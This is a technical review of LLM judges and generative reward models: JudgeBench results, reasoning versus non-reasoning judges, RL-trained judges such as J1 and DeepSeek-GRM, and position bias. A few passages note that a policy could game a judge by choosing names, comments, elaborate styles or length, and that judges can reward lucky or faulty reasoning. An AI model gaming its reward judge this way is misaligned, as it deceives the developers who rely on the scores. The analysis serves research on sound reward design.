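JudgeBench no longer separates the best judges from one another. With 350 pairs, a score of 94% has a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either way, and Opus 5.5 leads GPT-5.6 by five or six pairs, which is less than 2 points. The benchmark still separates judges that reason from judges that don't. Developers often have to choose between these two kinds, because cost matters when a training step needs thousands of grades. GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments in the tests by Li and colleagues. Jev, a commercial model that returns only a verdict with probabilities, cost 4 cents for the same number and scored 78.6% on JudgeBench.

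Few of Jev's losses seem to be due to errors in the answer key. Li and colleagues took 69 JudgeBench items on which Jev or GPT-6 Astra disputed the label and had people re-examine them without knowing which model had given which verdict. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 items and with Jev on one.

### Is judging easier than solving?

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and a judge of pairs can also rely on one of the two answers being right. If judging is easier, a modest judge could train a policy that solves the task better than the judge does. Tan and colleagues tested whether judging is easier by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. Each cell below gives the share of questions that the model solved, followed by its strict accuracy as a judge.

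| Model | Mathematics | Coding | All 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% | 54.6% / 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% | 64.6% / 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% | 57.7% / 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% | 40.3% / 47.1% |

(The published table gives Llama's solving score in mathematics as 63.27%, which can't be a share of 56 questions. The figures for mathematics and reasoning have evidently changed places, and the table above puts them back.)

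Overall, the four models were about as good at judging answers as at solving the problems themselves. All four were better at judging than solving in mathematics, and worse in coding. Tan and colleagues infer that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot and that code is harder to evaluate. This is probably because a judge that has solved a maths problem can look for the answer that ends in the same number. Having written a correct program helps much less, because two programs can look quite different and both work, or look nearly identical and differ on one unusual input. A judge that can't run them has to trace them line by line.

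But some of the coding gap may come from the scoring, because a solver gets one attempt per question while a judge has to be right twice on each pair. Gemini's 26.2% is close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so it may have been right in about half of its individual verdicts. Tan and colleagues don't give flip rates by category, so the size of this effect is unknown. The gap has since closed for the best judges. o3-mini at high effort judged all 42 coding pairs correctly, and Subramanian reports 98% for Opus 5.5.

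The overall figures are also lower than they would be if models guessed whenever they couldn't solve the question. A judge that solved 54.6% of the questions, was right on those, and guessed at random on the rest would have a strict accuracy of 54.6 + 45.4/4, or about 66%. GPT-4o scored 56.6%. So either it failed to recognise some correct answers it could produce itself, or it tended to pick the wrong answer on questions it got wrong. The second would be unsurprising, since every wrong answer in the set is a mistake GPT-4o had made.

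Newer experiments separate the two abilities more cleanly. Subramanian tested fourteen "decision models", which, like Jev, return probabilities in a single pass and write nothing. On their own, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on JudgeBench. Subramanian then gave them a short reference answer to each question, written by GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and asked whether each candidate's final answer agreed with it. Eleven of the fourteen then scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, level with the reasoning judges. The weakest model, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. Comparing an answer with a known solution is evidently easy, and the small models had lacked the solution. With a reference, the same 4-billion-parameter model reached only 79% on coding, which fits the idea that knowing one correct program gives little help in judging another.

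A model can also supply the missing solution itself. Subramanian found that Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% when it had to answer at once and 84.0% when it could reason first. On a laptop, reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, compared with 0.7 seconds for a decision model of the same size.

Li and colleagues found much the same boundary across different kinds of task. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 Astra when the verdict could be read directly from the text, as in checking an answer against a supplied passage. It trailed by 7 to 28 points in expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to derive the verdict. Jev's confidence was a fairly good indicator of which kind of task it was judging. When they sent the pairs Jev was less confident about to GPT-6 Astra, they closed 94% of the gap on JudgeBench, but this required sending 65% of the pairs.

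*SLMJury* (2026), however, compared sixteen small judges and found that verdicts limited to about ten tokens beat extended reasoning on mathematics for 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways. The best small judges scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but only 76% to 80% on a set of commonsense questions. Eight out of thirteen is close to an even split, and the mathematics was presumably easier than JudgeBench's problems, which GPT-4o couldn't solve reliably. Extended reasoning adds little when a judge can already see the answer without it.

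References are useful for training because every answer in a group can share one. In one of Subramanian's tests, each prompt came with sixteen answers, and the judge had to rank a correct one first. On prompts with a single right answer, Jev with a GPT-5.6 reference succeeded 90.8% of the time. GPT-5.6 succeeded 91.2% of the time by reasoning about each answer in turn, but cost sixteen times as much. However, a judge that relies on a reference is effectively an answer key with flexible matching, much like the equivalence judge described in the first section, so it can't reward correct answers when the reference is wrong.

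### Pairs written by a stronger model

Because GPT-4o wrote every answer in JudgeBench, the set may be unfairly hard for GPT-4o. To test this, Tan and colleagues repeated the construction with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer and got 270 pairs. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on the new pairs. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on the new pairs at 53.9%, slightly below its 56.6% on its own pairs.

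In the new set, 57% of the pairs are in the knowledge category, compared with 44% in the original. Applying Claude's original category scores to the new mix gives 63.8%, so the change of mix explains only about half a point of the nearly twenty-point fall.

Two other factors seem to contribute. The selection picks out questions that Claude in particular answers unreliably, which hurts Claude more than other judges. Claude was also the stronger model, so its wrong answers are probably harder for any judge to tell from its right ones. The later results support this second explanation. Four of the best decision models in Subramanian's study, none made by Anthropic, scored 81.1% to 84.6% on GPT-4o's pairs and 73.7% to 78.3% on Claude's.

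This applies directly when the policy grades itself, as in DeepSeek-V4. A judge with the same abilities as the policy is least accurate on questions the policy gets right only some of the time, which are the ones the policy can still learn from. (Self-preference can't be the cause, because both answers in each pair come from the same model.) The judge needs some advantage over the policy, such as more time to reason or a reference answer.

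### How far the scores can be trusted

With 350 pairs, a score near 60% is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and a score on the 42 coding pairs by about 15. GPT-4o's deficit as a judge of code is six pairs. Tan and colleagues checked whether the number of pairs mattered by enlarging the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770. Six models kept the same order, although individual scores moved by up to four points. The models' scores ranged from 35% to 63%, so the check supports the ranking of models that differ widely, but not of models with similar scores.

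*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more thorough test for code. It evaluated 26 judges on three tasks: writing code, repairing it and writing unit tests. Small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B could beat models of up to 70 billion parameters that didn't reason, which agrees with the JudgeBench results. But every judge was unstable when Jiang and colleagues reordered the answers, renamed variables (which doesn't change what a program does) or inserted misleading comments. A policy chooses its variable names and comments, though not the order in which a judge reads the answers, so training could push it towards names and comments that the judge scores higher.

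Contamination is harder to assess. The full set of 620 pairs has been public on Hugging Face, under the ScalerLab account, since October 2024 at the latest, and the source questions were public before that. LiveBench adds new questions every month so that models are less likely to have trained on them, but a fixed set of pairs loses this protection. Any model from 2026 may have been trained on the questions, or even the labels. The large gains from reasoning are evidence against memorised labels, because a model that had memorised them wouldn't need to reason to reproduce them. The gains don't rule out that a model memorised some of the source questions and recalls the answers while reasoning. Building new pairs the same way from new questions, with a stronger model writing the responses, would test for this and would probably also separate the leading judges again.

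The answer key covers only the final answer. With ten options, a blind guess is right one time in ten, and a bad argument can also lead to the correct letter. A judge that noticed the bad argument and preferred the other response would be marked wrong. In training, however, rewarding the lucky response also reinforces its bad argument. A judge that scores lower on JudgeBench because it checks the reasoning might therefore be the better source of reward.

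Judges score lower on tests that examine the reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) measured how well models find faulty steps in worked solutions. On a measure that balances performance on sound and faulty steps, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100, Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, and open models ranged from roughly 50 to 70. Mathematical proofs also test this ability, because they can't be graded by their last line. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Opus 4.7 agreed with human graders on whether a proof should pass in 85.5% of 200 cases. These scores aren't on the same scale as JudgeBench's and the models are somewhat older, but they suggest that 94% on final answers overstates how well judges follow an argument.

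*LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies least on provably right answers. LRBench has over 100,000 instances of long reasoning from medicine, law and academic reviewing. Its labels mark violations of six principles, including logical correctness, groundedness and helpfulness, and leading judges struggled to find the subtler errors. The benchmark covers more this way, but nobody can prove with an answer key whether a piece of legal reasoning is fair or helpful, so labels for those qualities can be wrong or debatable in the same ways as human preferences.

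### From checkable to open-ended questions

The most important objection to using JudgeBench to evaluate a reward source is that its pairs have provably right answers, while developers need a judge most where no answer key exists. A low score is still informative, because a judge that can't tell which of two physics answers is right is unlikely to notice a wrong dose in a page of medical advice. It is much less clear what a high score implies about tasks without an answer key.

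Subramanian had the same four general-purpose judges score 300 answers that people had rated for helpfulness. The judges' JudgeBench scores range from 70.1% to 94.7%, but their rank correlations with the human ratings were all between 0.43 and 0.44. Noise in the ratings may be hiding some differences, but the judges that were better at telling right from wrong were not visibly better at predicting what people find helpful. Cao and colleagues report a similar contrast within a single judge. Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% on JudgeBench and 73.8% on pairs that test instruction following, and it matched 59.0% of the labels in Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences. Since tastes differ, not every mismatch with those labels is an error, but the JudgeBench score was still a poor guide to Kimi-K3's verdicts on other kinds of question.

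Part of the explanation is that JudgeBench holds style nearly constant. RM-Bench, another set of pairs, deliberately varies it. Subramanian reports that GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 points less accurate on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was, and Haiku 5.5 was 19.2 points less accurate. A policy in training can change its style as well as its content, so its wrong answers may become more elaborate than its right ones.

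Open-ended answers also differ in many good qualities at once, and a judge has to weigh them against each other. Cao and colleagues asked 21 judges which of two answers was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or specificity. They then excluded two judges with severe order effects. Among the rest, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on the attributes 85.9% of the time. On one pair of home-workout plans, all 19 remaining judges found the same plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found the other more insightful, yet they split 8 to 11 on which was better. Agreement was lower, at 66.0%, on whether the final answer was correct, so the ability that JudgeBench measures still matters for such questions. But two judges with the same JudgeBench score could weigh specificity and insight differently, and policies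 trained on their rewards would then write different workout plans.

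## Judges trained to reason before they grade

Most of the reasoning judges tested on JudgeBench were general-purpose models with a judging prompt. Researchers also train models specifically to reason about answers before grading them. At first they did this by fine-tuning on written examples, but since 2025 they have mainly used reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can use the same labelled pairs as a scalar reward model, because nobody has to write out the correct reasoning. How much does the reasoning itself add, beyond what a stronger base model, more data or repeated sampling would give?

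### The first generative reward models

In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained small Gemma models to check solutions to maths problems. The judge reads a problem and one solution, writes a step-by-step check, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The reward is the probability that the model gives to "Yes":

r = p(Yes | problem, solution, written check)

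A second check of the same solution may catch an error the first missed, so Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 checks and averaged the probabilities. If three checks gave 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, the reward would be 0.6.

In one problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% bundle discount. The solution being graded treated $10 as the price of both bundled services together, so it priced the bundle at $8 and Tim's savings at $42. The correct figures are $16 and $34. A verifier trained to output a score with no text gave this solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier calculated the correct bundle price and gave the solution 0.0015.

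Reasoning helped more than replacing the numeric score with a word. A version that answered yes or no without reasoning first did about as well as the ordinary verifier, or slightly better. Reasoning also gave a larger advantage on harder problems. After training only on grade-school problems, the reasoning judge picked a correct solution to 91.1% of elementary maths questions, against 90.6% for the ordinary verifier, and to 53.5% of abstract algebra questions, against 50%.

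*Generative Reward Models*, from the same year, applied the idea to pairs of answers to general questions. Its main method samples several judgments of each labelled pair and matches one that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong one. It then trains the judge by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the reasoning that led to the right verdict more likely relative to the reasoning that led to the wrong one. Every judge in the comparison started from Llama 3.1 8B. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 labelled pairs. RewardBench, with about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, tested the judges on unfamiliar data.

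| Judge | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reasoning | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| Trained, no reasoning | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Trained, with reasoning | 73.9% | 81.9% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the prompted reasoning judge 77.8% on RewardBench.)

Reasoning before grading raised an untrained judge's score by about 15 points. After training, it added nothing on data similar to the training data and 3 points on RewardBench. Those 3 points may come from voting, since the reasoning judges took a majority vote over 32 samples and voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. The gap between judges that reasoned and judges that didn't was much larger when the training data consisted of maths, code and logic. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the judge that reasoned scored 87.2%, the one that didn't scored 70.8%, and the scalar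 reward model scored below chance. But on held-out data from the training set, the scalar model scored about 94%, slightly more than the reasoning judge's 90.2%.

The judge's score also depended on whose reasoning it learned from. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful judgments left it at about 77% on RewardBench, while fine-tuning it on GPT-4's gave 70.5%. This is probably because a model trained on another model's reasoning writes something different when it judges an unfamiliar pair of responses. In reinforcement learning, the judge learns from its own reasoning.

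### Reinforcement learning on labelled pairs

The basic loop is the GRPO procedure from the burn example, except that the judge is now the model in training:

1. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, one of which the data label as better.
2. It writes several judgments of this pair, each with its own reasoning and verdict.
3. A program gives a judgment 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
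4. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages and updates the judge.

If six of eight judgments of a pair are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Like a policy, the judge learns only from pairs that it sometimes judges correctly and sometimes incorrectly.

A judge's verdict can be checked against a label even when the underlying prompt has no answer key. If the label is wrong or a matter of taste, the judge still learns to reproduce it.

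In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues built DeepSeek-GRM, a judge based on Google's Gemma-2-27B. It first writes principles, which are criteria chosen for the question at hand, then uses them to critique the answers and score each from 1 to 10. It can judge one answer or several at once. Liu and colleagues first taught it this format using sampled judgments, after discarding those with wrong verdicts and the questions that were always judged correctly. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, where a judgment earned +1 if it gave the highest score to the answer labeled best, and −1 otherwise. Without the principles, its average over four benchmarks dropped from 69.9% to 67.5%.

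DeepSeek-GRM also adds voting. The judge repeats the whole process, including writing the principles, and adds up the scores. With 32 repetitions, an answer's total can be anything from 32 to 320, so ties become rarer. A separate scalar model, the meta reward model, estimates how likely each judgment is to be correct, and only the half rated most likely to be correct count towards the total.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models as judges on only 22,000 pairs of answers, none of them labelled by people. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer is a wrong one. For 17,000 real user requests, a language model wrote a distorted version of each request and answered it, and that answer served as the worse answer to the original. Each pair appears in both orders within the same training batch, which allows a stricter reward that the judge earns only if it is right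 in both orders. On JudgeBench, this reward raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's strict accuracy from 42.0% to 45.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge, which scores one answer at a time. It was rewarded whenever the better answer of a pair got the higher score, so it needed no labels for individual answers.

The judges in *RM-R1* (2025) write their own rubrics and then use them to justify a verdict. They learn first from high-quality examples of reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. Removing either training stage, or the step in which the judge categorises the task, made them worse. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, groups RM-R1 with DeepSeek-GRM among the models that generate their own criteria. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) learns to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without supplied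 examples, and can use more computation on questions where the right reward isn't obvious.

### Gains over the same base model

Whitehouse and colleagues provide the most useful figures for separating the effect of training from that of the base model. Besides JudgeBench, they used Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has a Correctness part made of checkable pairs and a Preference part built from Chatbot Arena votes. Only the JudgeBench column uses strict accuracy.

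| Judge | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3% | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| J1, trained from it | 42.0% | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.6% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| The same, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 46.0% | 71.1% | 66.1% |
| J1, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B), prompted | 68.9% | 76.5% | 68.0% |

At 70 billion parameters, training raised the judge's score by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness, which tests whether it can find the right answer, but by only 0.4 on PPE Preference, which tests whether it can predict what people would choose. General reasoning training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 produced most of the same gain on PPE Correctness but no gain on JudgeBench.

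The smaller model gained nearly 10 points on JudgeBench, but its average accuracy per order rose only from 54.9% to 57.3%. The rest of the gain came mainly from contradicting itself less, as its flip rate fell from 37.4% to 27.7%. Similarly, the pointwise version's score rose from 46.3% to 57.7%, but ties count as failures, and the share of ties fell from 26.9% to 8.0%. Breaking ties at random would give about 59.8% before training and 61.7% after, a difference well within the noise for 350 pairs. On the 12,700 pairs of PPE Correctness, the same calculation gives a rise from about 55.5% to 58.5%, which is small but unlikely to be chance. Fewer ties are useful even if the judge is no more accurate, because two answers with equal scores get equal advantages.

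Comparisons between recipes are harder to interpret because the base models differ. J1 with 70 billion parameters scored 69.6% on PPE as a whole, and DeepSeek-GRM-27B scored 62.2%. Whitehouse and colleagues take this gap as evidence for their training method and data, but Llama 3.3 70B already scored 65.8% before they trained it, which accounts for about half of the gap.

The fairest comparison for DeepSeek-GRM is a scalar reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on the same base model with all the compatible data. The scalar model averaged 68.6% over the four benchmarks, and DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% with a single judgment. But writing principles and critiques evidently didn't make DeepSeek-GRM better at spotting wrong answers. On PPE Correctness, it scored 59.8% with a single judgment and 63.2% with 32 judgments and the meta reward model, while the scalar model scored 66.7%.

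Small reasoning judges from 2025 didn't generally beat good scalar models either. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues averaged scores over five benchmarks:

| Model | Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 1.2 million, then 237,000 by RL | 65.2% |
| RM-R1-7B, two versions | 9,000, then 64,000 by RL | 67.2% and 70.1% |
| Skywork 8B, scalar | 44,000 | 76.5% |
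| Reasoning judge on Qwen3-8B | 9,000, then 21,000 by RL | 76.9% |

The last of these, which Zhang and colleagues trained as a baseline, matched the scalar model with less data than the earlier judges used, but it also started from a newer base model. Progress in general-purpose models has since raised scores more than any of these recipes did. The 70-billion-parameter J1 judge averaged 70.8% on JudgeBench across the two response orders. In Subramanian's 2026 tests, a general-purpose 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 84.0% when it reasoned.

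### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some models have a switch for reasoning, which allows a cleaner test. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with reasoning on and off, and showed them every pair in both orders. The results for the largest, with 4 billion parameters, were:

| Category | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Off, with a rubric | Extra computing for reasoning |
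|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 1.5 times |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% | 2.5 times |

Averaged over the categories, reasoning added 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Showing the judge seven worked examples instead added 4.5 points and used eight times the computation, because the judge had to process the examples again with every pair. These multiples count arithmetic operations. They understate the delay from reasoning, because a processor can read a long prompt in parallel but has to write the reasoning one token at a time.

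Almost all the gain is in Chat Hard and Reasoning, where the better answer isn't obvious. On safety, a rubric helped much more than reasoning did. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that judging safety is mostly a matter of applying a policy. A judge can't work out a developer's policy by reasoning about the answers, but the rubrics spelled it out, including when a refusal is excessive.

Safety rubrics did not help the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, although the paper describes their advantage as consistent across model sizes. That model's accuracy on safety was 47.8%, which the rubric lowered to 44.0% and reasoning barely changed (48.1%). Its accuracy on Chat Hard stayed below 50% with or without reasoning. On the Reasoning category, though, reasoning raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 70.3%, so the model could evidently use extra steps to check a calculation but not to judge a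 difficult conversation.

Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less susceptible to padding. When another model lengthened the wrong answer, the judge's verdict stayed the same in 83.5% of cases with reasoning and 73.9% without.

### When more reasoning stops helping

A developer can get more reasoning from a judge by sampling more judgments or asking for longer ones. DeepSeek-GRM's average score was 67.9% with one sampled judgment, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Adding the meta reward model helped more than adding votes beyond eight, raising the score to 72.0% with eight judgments and 72.8% with 32. J1 gained even less from voting. At 70 billion parameters, sampling 32 judgments instead of one raised its PPE score from 69.6% to 70.4%, while increasing the output from about 500 tokens per pair to about 16,000. Voting removes errors that vary from one sample to the next, but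 it can't correct a misreading that the judge repeats in every sample.

The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, on 300 pairs from RewardBench and found it worse than a smaller model they had fine-tuned as a judge. They concluded that long reasoning does little to improve general-purpose judging. But Whitehouse and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1 at 90.6% on RewardBench, about the same as DeepSeek-GRM's best result of 90.4% with 32 judgments. The prompt or the small sample may explain Liu and colleagues' low result, so I wouldn't put much weight on their conclusion.

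The kind of reasoning seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared breadth with depth. In breadth reasoning, the judge works through criteria such as tone, clarity and accuracy, merged from several independent judgments. For depth, it first solves the task itself, then assesses the answers against its own solution on fewer criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on each kind, and on a mixture that used breadth for preference pairs and depth for pairs with checkable answers. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts.

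| Reasoning in the training examples | Preference, before and after RL | Correctness, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% → 68.9% | 72.2% → 76.4% |
| Breadth only | 69.3% → 71.0% | 70.2% → 71.5% |
| Depth only | 65.9% → 71.0% | 72.8% → 77.7% |
| Mixture | 70.0% → 72.6% | 73.5% → 78.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that each kind of reasoning helps on one kind of task and hurts on the other. Their results before reinforcement learning support this. Afterwards, the depth-only judge does as well on preferences as the breadth-only judge, and only the breadth-only judge still does worse than the ordinary judge on one kind of task. Having learned only to list more criteria, it remains 5 points worse at identifying correct answers. Listing more criteria is a poor substitute for solving the problem, which is consistent with how much reference solutions helped small judges on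 JudgeBench.

Often the judge can skip the reasoning. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, have the model answer several times without long reasoning and measure how far the answers agree:

consensus = (number of samples giving the most common answer) / (number of samples)

If the consensus is at least 0.8, the model keeps the common answer. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning and a small scoring model picks the best. About 58% of the benchmark samples needed only the short version, and Xue and colleagues report that the method reduced computation and improved accuracy.

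The rule needs care when the judge chooses between two options. A judge guessing at random has a 37.5% chance of splitting 4–1 or better over five samples, which is enough agreement to skip the reasoning. With ten samples, the chance of at least 80% agreement falls to 11%. A judge with a stable bias will give the same verdict on every sample, however many are drawn. High consensus therefore shows only that more samples wouldn't change the verdict, which may still be wrong.

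### Answers from newer models and unseen questions

A judge learns from answers by the models available at the time, and then has to grade a policy that is improving. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this with two groups of models. The weaker group solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the stronger, mostly newer group solved 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues made checkable pairs from each group's answers, trained judges on one group and tested them on both. For Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO, strict accuracy changed as follows, in points relative to the top left cell:

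| | Tested on weaker models' answers | Tested on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weaker models' answers | 0 | −5.5 |
| Trained on stronger models' answers | +0.2 | +1.5 |

Most of the 5.5-point drop seems to come from the judge's unfamiliarity with the stronger models' answers rather than from better models making subtler mistakes. In the second row, a judge trained on those answers was slightly more accurate on them than on the weaker models' answers. Across three base models and three training methods, every judge trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points and lowered accuracy on the weaker models' answers by at most 3.3 points.

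Developers may not have to retrain judges from scratch. Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on weaker answers and continued training them on stronger ones. This gave nearly all of the benefit of retraining from scratch for two of the three base models, and about half of it for Llama.

New questions were a bigger problem. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training data, and on questions it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points, and the drop was generally largest for the largest base model. Presumably the judges had partly learned the solutions to the training questions. A developer could use this by training the judge on the same prompts used to train the policy, but the judge's accuracy on those prompts would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on others.

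These judges wrote explanations, but they were trained on a teacher model's judgments, not by reinforcement learning. *Generative Reward Models* suggests that judges generalise better when they learn from their own reasoning, so judges like J1 might lose less performance, but Singh and colleagues didn't test that. None of the answers came from a policy trained to maximise the judge's score, which is a harder kind of change for a judge to withstand.

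### What a reward for verdicts leaves unchecked

All of these methods check the verdict but not whether the written reasons are right. In an example from *Generative Reward Models*, a user asks for the names of two ocean animals. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The trained judge correctly prefers the first because the second names three. But it also complains that the first answer "only mentions two examples", which is what the user asked for. Under GRPO, a correct verdict like this one would raise the probability of every token before it, including the complaint.

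When a judge has only two possible verdicts, faulty reasoning often reaches the correct one by luck and is rewarded. Suppose 40% of a judge's judgments rest on sound reasoning and are always right, while the other 60% rest on faulty reasoning and are right half the time. Then 70% of the judgments earn the reward, and 43% of those (30 out of 70) rest on faulty reasoning. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues met this problem when they collected model-written checks to train their maths verifiers. Many poor checks remained even after they kept only those with correct verdicts, so they gave the model writing the checks a reference solution, which made real errors easier to find. The resulting verifiers were clearly better.

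Lucky guesses are the milder problem, because sound reasoning still earns more reward on average and training should gradually favour it. A bad reason that usually agrees with the labels is harder to get rid of. If the better answer is the longer one in 80% of the training pairs, a judge can earn the reward 80% of the time by preferring length and writing a plausible justification. J1's stricter reward makes lucky guesses rarer, since the judge has to be right with the answers in both orders, but a judge that prefers length can still pick the longer answer both times. Telling the judge the correct verdict in advance doesn't solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues did this to collect examples for DeepSeek-GRM, the judge sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

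In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained two models in turn, one to write a rubric for each prompt and the other to judge a pair of answers by it. They trained the judge first because its updates are less noisy. With a fixed rubric, the noise in the judge's updates is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct verdict. When the rubric writer is learning, p also varies from one rubric to the next, which adds more noise. The proof that the judge's updates are less noisy assumes that the rubric writer's gradients aren't much smaller than the judge's. The method raised average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 4.7%.

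The rubric writer earns its reward when the judge's verdict matches the label, so a criterion that predicts the labels for the wrong reason earns as much as a good one. The judge gets an additional format reward for addressing each criterion, explaining its view and giving an overall justification before the decision, even if the explanation is false.

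## Position bias

The order in which a pairwise judge reads two answers can affect its verdict. Position bias is a systematic tendency to favour one slot in the prompt, whichever answer is in it. A judge can also be randomly inconsistent, changing its verdict between calls with the same prompt without favouring either slot. Both faults make a judge change which answer it prefers when the two are swapped, so the flip rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

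### What a swap test measures

When a judge that must pick a winner changes its verdict after the two responses are swapped, it has chosen the same position both times. If these reversals are random, each position should win about half of them. A lopsided split shows that the judge favors one position.

An even split is harder to read, because a judge might lean towards the first slot on some questions and the second on others. Repeating identical calls settles the matter. If order has no effect, a swap is just one more repeat, and the flip rate should equal the repeat rate, the share of verdicts that change when the judge gets exactly the same prompt again. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks answer A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability when A comes second. If the calls are independent, then

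flip rate − repeat rate = average of (p₁ − p₂)²

so any excess over the repeat rate comes from the order.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and a program made them revise each summary until it was about a tenth as long as its article. The longer summary won 74% of comparisons before this step and 57% after it. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders, which gave 1,200 pairs per judge. One version of the prompt put the article before the summaries, and the other put it after them. The repeat rates were measured on 50 of the articles, with the summaries first.

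| Judge | Article first: first slot twice / second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice / second slot twice | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | 7.2% / 25.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | 10.2% / 35.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | 8.4% / 40.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | 11.3% / 12.3% | 14.9% |

The two numbers in each cell add up to the flip rate, which ranges from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. With the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b flipped on 24% of pairs, but it would have changed about 15% of its verdicts without any swap, so more than half of its flips look random. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 46% of pairs and almost never changed its verdict when the same prompt was repeated, so nearly all of its flips are due to the order.

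Moving the article reversed the direction of the position bias in three of the four judges. In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. A developer therefore can't use a judge's bias measured with one prompt to correct for its bias in another.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the answer in the first slot in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, although it leaned towards the second slot in both layouts above.

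### Adding an "equal" option

A judge that has to pick a winner can't report that two answers are equally good. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge would have called a tie. If a judge picks A 60% of the time when forced, it might prefer A 60% of the time and B 40%, or it might prefer A 30% of the time, B 20%, and see no difference in the other half.

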